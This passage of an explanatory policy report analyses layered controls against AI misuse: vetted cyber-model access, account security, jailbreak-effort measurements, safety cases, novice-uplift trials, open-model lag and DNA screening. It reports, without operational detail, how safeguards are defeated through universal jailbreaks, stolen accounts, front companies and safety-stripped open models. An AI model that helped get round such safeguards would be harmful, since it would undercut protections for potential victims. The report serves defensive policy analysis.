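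OpenAI now requires individual Daybreak users to have a hardware security key, a small device that proves who they are when they log in. The key stores a secret that never leaves the device and works only with the genuine website, so a criminal can't steal the secret with a fake login page. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* argues that this makes stolen accounts much harder and more expensive to create and resell. The argument is sound, though the alliance promotes such keys.

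A hardware key protects only the login, though, so malware can still steal a session after the user has logged in. Anthropic's stricter tiers partly deal with this by requiring devices that the organisation controls, and Specialized Access also requires protection against malware. Defense Access requires neither, but Anthropic makes Defense Access members replace their API keys every week and will stop allowing the keys from 15 December 2026. Weekly replacement would have forced the lone political hacker who worked for a month with stolen keys to keep stealing new ones.

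None of this stops an approved user who decides to misuse the model. Suppose each user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year. A team of 75 would have about a 7% chance of at least one case (1 − 0.999⁷⁵ ≈ 0.07), compared with about 2.5% for a team of 25. But 200 teams of 75 would have about 15 cases a year in total. Limiting team size therefore helps, but a large programme should still expect some insiders to misuse the model.

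Employers can watch their own staff more closely than a developer can. OpenAI's contract gives them a financial reason to do so, because it makes most customers cover the cost of third-party claims if somebody misuses their access. OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits that its users set, according to the company's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. That should prevent some accidents, but a dishonest user can set limits that include the victim.

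### Who gets left out?

Large companies pass these checks most easily because they already have registered businesses, certified staff and security departments. A volunteer who maintains important free software may have none of these. O'Shei worries that vetting protects companies that can afford expensive contracts but leaves independent maintainers to deal with whatever the models find.

The companies have tried to address this. Anthropic accepts individual maintainers for Defense Access and aims to answer them within two days. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion for subsidised access, training and technical support. Maintainers can apply for some of this help, though OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns that applying guarantees neither money nor access to a model. Maintainers can also benefit without using the model if an approved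 company finds a flaw in their software and sends them a working fix.

Researchers in some countries have fewer options. Daybreak isn't available everywhere, and Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* reports that OpenAI is tightening access for high-risk organisations and jurisdictions. Anthropic considers whether somebody could compel an organisation to hand over its access, according to the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*. An honest researcher could therefore be turned away because of what their government might do. This is unfair to the researcher, but the concern is reasonable, because an organisation can't guarantee that it will protect its access if local law can force it to cooperate.

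### Should companies make these decisions?

A hospital's security team may depend on a private company to judge whether its work is legitimate, and may get very little explanation if the company says no. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user complained of being rejected after passing the identity check. Support staff replied that they couldn't explain the result and that the programme had no appeals. OpenAI now lets some applicants try again, but that isn't the same as a review by somebody else.

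Developers have reasons to keep control over who gets the riskiest abilities. They know what their models can do, they see the first signs of misuse, and they can change the rules in days, while a new law might take years. They also have good reason not to explain exactly why they rejected an applicant, because a criminal could use the explanation to improve the next application.

But commercial interests could influence developers, who might be generous to a large customer or slow to approve a competitor. Government involvement doesn't fully solve this. Anthropic works with the US government to review every organisation that applies for Specialized Access, so a company that tests Brazil's power grid may need the approval of officials who don't answer to Brazilians. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. Some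 people would welcome this, while others would object to a company making that choice.

Using outside evidence makes vetting fairer. Anthropic accepts professional certificates, membership of recognised security groups and public credit for finding flaws, so other organisations have already done part of the judging. Developers could also publish how many applicants they reject from each country and let an independent panel hear appeals. The panel could see the confidential reasons for a rejection without revealing them to the applicant.

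### What would a misuser do instead?

A novice with no security work to describe will probably fail the application or never apply. They can still use the public version of the model or download one with its safeguards removed, which is enough for simple scams. Vetting should make the most difference when the novice needs expert guidance that no open model can provide, as they might for a biological weapon.

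A criminal group could try to get around vetting by stealing an approved account, bribing an employee or setting up a front company, but each of these takes time and may leave evidence. If the group can make enough money with an open model, it has little reason to take the risk. Vetting is therefore most likely to affect attacks that need the best model, and the group may postpone those until open models catch up.

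A state can create false identities that are hard to detect, or pressure a company that already has access. The state may also have its own skilled hackers and models. Vetting could still force it to use a weaker model or risk exposing a useful agent.

Vetting can't control who uses a model once its weights are public, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's permission. If a developer plans to publish the weights of a model with dangerous cyber abilities, it can give defenders access a few months earlier, but they will have only until the release date to fix what vulnerabilities they can.

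## How much harder does misuse become when controls are combined?

No single control catches all AI misuse. Someone using a stolen account can pass an identity check, and a tired reviewer can dismiss a real threat. Developers and governments therefore combine several controls, an approach called defence in depth. How much this helps depends on whether the controls fail for different reasons and whether misusers can bypass them all.

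### Slices of Swiss cheese

The usual picture of defence in depth is a row of slices of Swiss cheese. The psychologist James Reason made it famous as a way to explain accidents in industry and medicine. Each slice is a safeguard, each hole is a weakness, and harm happens only when the holes line up.

In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues applied the Swiss cheese model to AI, with four layers: the model's training, the filters around it during use, monitoring after release, and society's ability to resist and recover from harm. They describe all current techniques as flawed but expect them to protect much better when layered.

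How much combining controls helps depends on whether they miss the same misuse attempts. If an identity check, an automatic filter and a usage monitor each miss 10% of attempts, and their mistakes are independent, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If all three miss the same attempts, 100 in 1,000 succeed, and the second and third controls add no protection.

Real controls are probably somewhere in between. Suppose each control misses 10% of attempts, including the same 2%, which come from stolen accounts belonging to approved security researchers. If the controls' other mistakes are independent, about 2.05% of attempts get past all three controls, 20 times as many as with fully independent controls. A fourth control with the same weakness would reduce this only to 2.00%, while halving the number of stolen accounts would reduce it to about 1%. Fixing a weakness that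 several controls share is therefore often better than adding another control.

Misusers can also try again. Even if only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the provider closes accounts for misuse, and each failed attempt carries a 5% risk of closure, the chance of succeeding before losing the account is about 2%. With ten accounts, that chance rises to 18%, so the provider also needs to recognise banned users who come back.

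### How the holes line up

Human reviewers usually see only what software has flagged. If the software misses 10% of misuse and the reviewers wrongly dismiss 10% of the real cases they see, the two together miss 19%. The reviewers protect innocent users from false alarms, but they can catch misuse that the software missed only if they have some other way to find it, such as following up tips from the police.

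Some controls rely on the same credential. A thief who takes over a security tester's vetted account bypasses the identity check and gets fewer refusals. The thief's requests also look like normal security testing, and the records point to the tester. Chips have a similar problem, since ping-based location checks and proofs of what a chip has run could both rely on the same secret key inside the chip.

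Similar design is another cause. If a company builds its filter from the same model the filter is meant to check, a request that gets past one may also get past the other. This risk grows as developers use AI for more of the reviewing.

Someone who runs a model at home with its safeguards removed avoids most of the controls in one step. *The Open-Weight Paradox* compares five threats with four layers of control (hardware, software, institutions and legal liability) and finds that no layer addresses all five. For example, liability can make a company more careful, but it has little effect on people who misuse models outside a business. Some of the hardware measures in the comparison, such as limits on what unverified chips can run, don't exist yet.

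### Misusers take the cheapest route

Layered controls only help if the misuser has to go through them. The table shows invented costs for a criminal group that wants a model to help with fraud. The costs include computing, staff time and the risk of being caught.

| Route | At first | After the closed model's developer adds identity checks | After cloud providers add checks too |
|---|---|---|---|
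| Closed model | $2,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Downloaded safety-stripped model | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Rented chips to train a model | $3 million | $3 million | $4 million |
| **Cheapest route** | **$2,000** | **$5,000** | **$5,000** |

The identity checks add $18,000 to the cost of misusing the closed model but only $3,000 to the cost of the fraud, because the group switches to the stripped model. The checks would stop a fraud expected to bring in $4,000 but not one expected to bring in $50,000. The cloud providers' checks don't affect the fraud, because they add $1 million to a route the group was never going to take.

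If the group needs an ability that no open model has, the stripped model is useless and the identity checks add the full $18,000. Until an open model gains that ability, the checks add six times as much as they do when an open model is good enough.

Misusers sometimes switch routes, as Zhipu did when it gave up on distilling Claude Fable. But they don't always choose the cheapest one. Anthropic still catches criminals using Claude, although they could download thousands of models stripped of their safeguards for free. They may find Claude better or more convenient, or they may not expect to be caught. A control on one route can therefore reduce misuse even when another route is cheaper, but there is no good measurement of how many people give up rather than switch.

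For some tasks, open models are already cheaper to use than closed ones, before any controls are added. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the two on simulated cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). A long run cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far than the others, so its low cost overstates its advantage. The open models' safeguards also did little to hinder the attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a separate test by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky cyber and biology tasks it received.

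### How long it takes to defeat safeguards

The best measurements of added difficulty come from AISI's own experts, who try to get round developers' safeguards and record how long it takes. They look for a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many kinds of harmful request. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that finding one took 40 times as much effort on the newer of two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours.

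This improvement is real but narrow. The 40-fold figure is for biological misuse, and AISI says the time has risen only for certain models and kinds of request. Its experts still found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested.

Seven hours of an expert's time might cost $1,400 at $200 an hour. A state or a large criminal group can easily afford that, but it is a much bigger obstacle to a novice, who doesn't have the skill and may not know anyone who does. A long attack also gives the provider more time to notice and close the account. But an expert who finds a method can share it, and everyone else can then use it with little effort until the developer fixes the weakness.

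Expert hours may also be becoming outdated as a measure. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that could defeat even the best-defended systems, which reduces the need for skilled people. In July, the Singapore Consensus by Bengio and colleagues still said that people could "consistently" get round the safeguards on models with dangerous biological and chemical abilities.

### Estimating the risk that remains

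Knowing that an attack takes seven hours doesn't tell a developer whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A safety case tries to answer that question. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In May 2025 AISI published an example that covers safeguards against misuse. An imaginary developer goes through these steps:

1. It hires experts to attack its safeguards and estimates how much effort a misuser would need.
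2. It estimates how many people would try to cause a particular harm, and how much the model would improve their chances.
3. It combines the two to estimate how much misuse the safeguards discourage.
4. It repeats the tests while people are using the model, and responds if the estimated risk becomes too high.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 people a year attempt a serious crime. Each has a 1% chance of success alone and 5% with the model's help, so an unprotected model would raise the expected number of successes from one to five. If safeguards make 80 of the 100 give up on the model, those 80 go back to a 1% chance and the other 20 keep their 5% chance. The expected number of successes falls to 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, which means the safeguards have removed 80% of the added risk.

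That assumes the 80 people have no other model to use. If they switch to an open model that gives them a 4% chance, the expected number is 3.2 + 1 = 4.2, and the safeguards have removed only 20% of the added risk. The developer's tests would give the same result in both cases, so a safety case also has to cover what other models people can get.

The number of people who would try and the share who would give up are also very hard to estimate, because serious attacks are rare and the people planning them can't be surveyed. The method is still useful because it requires the developer to state its guesses, which outsiders can dispute.

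### How much do models help novices?

Controls can prevent only the harm that models would otherwise add, and it is uncertain how much they would add in the case of biological weapons. A randomised trial has tested how much models help novices in a real laboratory.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices laboratory tasks of the kind used in virus research. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the other had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

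The trial is good evidence that those models didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. But only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes both some reduction in success and a substantial increase.

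AISI found a much clearer effect on planning. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions for a procedure in virus research, compared with people who had only the internet. The probability of success increased by a smaller factor. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 1 to 4, and multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of about 54%, which is 2.7 times as high. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes the result as almost five times more likely, which treats odds as probability.

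The two results are compatible, because writing a good plan is easier than carrying it out. A beginner can follow correct instructions and still contaminate a sample. AISI also found that models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people solve problems during laboratory work, so the gap between planning and carrying out the work could shrink. Transformer reports that novices with AI completed some hard laboratory tasks in AISI's internal studies, but without a published comparison group, we can't tell how much of their success was due to AI.

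AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025, and the trial used slightly older ones, so neither can show how much the models of late 2026 would help a novice. A new trial takes months, so the evidence will probably always be at least one generation of models behind.

### How long before open models catch up?

Controls on a closed model stop limiting access to an ability once an open-weight model has it. The time by which open models lag behind closed ones is therefore a rough estimate of how long those controls delay misuse.

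Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on a general index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

In cybersecurity the lag is longer. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that in October the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Other estimates vary with the tests and the date:

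| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public tests | 4–6 months |
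| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private tests | 8–10 months |

The difference between public and private tests suggests that open models may be further behind than the headline figures imply. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, but not for a test whose questions are secret.

Closed models were the only way to get Kimi's level of ability for 64 days, until Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. Raschka's lag of 93 days isn't quite the delay that controls achieved, because the lag grows by a day every day after a release until somebody releases a better open model. The other leading open models that Raschka lists were between 71 and 175 days behind at release.

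A misuser with little money may have to wait longer, because the largest open models need expensive servers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer match the best models within a year. But the misuser can avoid that wait by renting a server or using a company that hosts large open models.

The lag between closed and open models can hide how quickly the danger is growing. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi had matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks. AISI put the lag at four to five months and judged that it had broadly held since July. But Anthropic had offered the Mythos family only to selected organisations, while anyone can download Kimi, and Kimi refused none of AISI's tasks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches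 Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42. Neither model completed the hardest network, and a simulation can't show how either would do against a real company's security staff.

Controls at other steps could make the lag longer. Limits on chips might slow the companies that train the best open models, and blocking distillation would make it harder for them to copy closed ones. This may be the best argument for combining controls that seem unrelated, since each extra month of lag makes vetted access to closed models more valuable. So far there is little sign of this effect in the data. AISI measured a lag of 6–10 months in cybersecurity through most of 2025 and 4–7 months in July 2026, although chip restrictions had been in force since 2022. Nobody can observe whether the lag would have shrunk faster without them.

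### What can defenders do in that time?

Early access for defenders adds to the lag, so two months of early access and a six-month lag would give defenders eight months to fix flaws.

But a fix protects users only once they have it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studied the delay before fixes reached users of the Firefox browser. For six releases, GLM-5.3 turned public security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. Software makers may therefore have to deliver updates within hours or keep the details of a fix private until users have it.

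Defenders are already struggling with the amount of work. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of serious flaws disclosed in October, which some called "Black October". More people and money are going into repairs, but emergency response teams are under strain. Lambert expects the number of newly found flaws to take a long time to level off.

Some governments seem to have stopped counting on controls to keep powerful hacking abilities away from attackers. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think such abilities can be limited to well-meaning users.

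Biology is different because a misuser needs physical materials as well as knowledge. Many laboratories order DNA from companies that make it, and screening those orders creates a barrier outside AI:

1. A customer sends the company the genetic sequence they want.
2. Software compares the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, and the company checks who the customer is.
3. An expert examines any match and may ask the customer what the DNA is for.
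4. The company fills the order or refuses it.

Screening DNA orders works the same way whether the customer got help from a closed model, a model stripped of its safeguards or a textbook. It is also unlikely to fail for the same reasons as a chatbot's safeguards. If each missed 10% of attempts independently, only 1% would get past both. However, attackers can turn to a company that doesn't screen, so screening has to cover nearly all suppliers. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) lists worldwide screening of DNA orders as a research priority, which suggests that a lot of work remains. Setting up such a system takes years, far longer than open models take to catch up with closed ones, so it has to be ready before a dangerous ability appears.

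The Consensus also made society's resilience one of its four main areas of research in 2026, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough.

### Which combination suits which misuser?

The easiest route to misuse varies between misusers, so no single combination of controls works against all of them. The table matches each kind of misuser with the controls that seem most likely to help. These matches are judgements based on uneven evidence, since few of the combinations have been tested.

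| Misuser | Likely route | Most useful combination | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice sending scams | Public chatbot or small open model | Account monitoring, bank checks | Letters written on a home computer |
| Novice seeking a biological weapon | Strongest model they can reach | Vetted access, filtered training data, DNA screening | People with real laboratory skills |
| Criminal group | Stolen accounts or an open model | Secure logins, links between banned accounts, fast software updates, bank checks | Groups in countries that won't arrest them |
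| Company copying a closed model | Thousands of false accounts | Bans on whole groups of accounts, summarised reasoning | Conversations bought from other users |
| State training its own model | Smuggled or rented chips | Ping-based checks, cloud providers' checks, protection of closed models' weights | Chips it already owns or makes itself |
| State hacking its rivals | Its own tools, any available model | Fast software updates, shared warnings between companies | Most well-funded operations |

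Most of the useful controls against scammers and state hackers are outside AI. The models they need are already public, so banks and software makers can do more to stop them than AI developers can.

AI controls matter most for the novice seeking a weapon, who depends heavily on outside help. Each control in that row works at a different point. Filtering the training data could also partly cover open models. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering was effective in open models that work with proteins, without much damage to their other abilities, but that later fine-tuning might undo it. A novice may not be able to do that fine-tuning, but someone more skilled could do it once and share the fine-tuned model.

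### What combined controls cost honest users

Each extra control also creates more chances to block somebody by mistake. Suppose that three independent controls each miss 10% of misuse and wrongly block 1% of honest requests. The result depends on whether one control can block a request by itself or two have to agree:

| Rule | Successful misuse attempts out of 1,000 | Honest requests blocked out of 1 million |
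|---|---|---|
| One control only | 100 | 10,000 |
| Any one of three can block | 1 | About 29,700 |
| Two of three must agree | 28 | About 300 |

Letting any control block a request gives the strongest protection but almost triples the number of legitimate requests blocked by mistake. Requiring two controls to agree stops more misuse and blocks fewer legitimate requests than a single control does. This would suit scam letters, where one missed attempt does limited damage and millions of honest people write similar text. For help with biological weapons, one success could be a disaster and few people have a legitimate need to ask, so it makes more sense to let any control block the request and give approved researchers a separate way to get access.

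Besides having some requests blocked, honest users spend time on applications, give up some privacy and pay for the checks through higher prices.

Controls can also wrongly block the same people repeatedly. If one developer rejects a security researcher because it considers their country high-risk, other developers will probably do the same, and the researcher may have trouble renting chips too. If the controls' mistakes overlap completely, they block 10,000 honest requests in a million instead of 29,700. But the people who made those 10,000 requests have no approved route left, and many will turn to an open model that nobody monitors.
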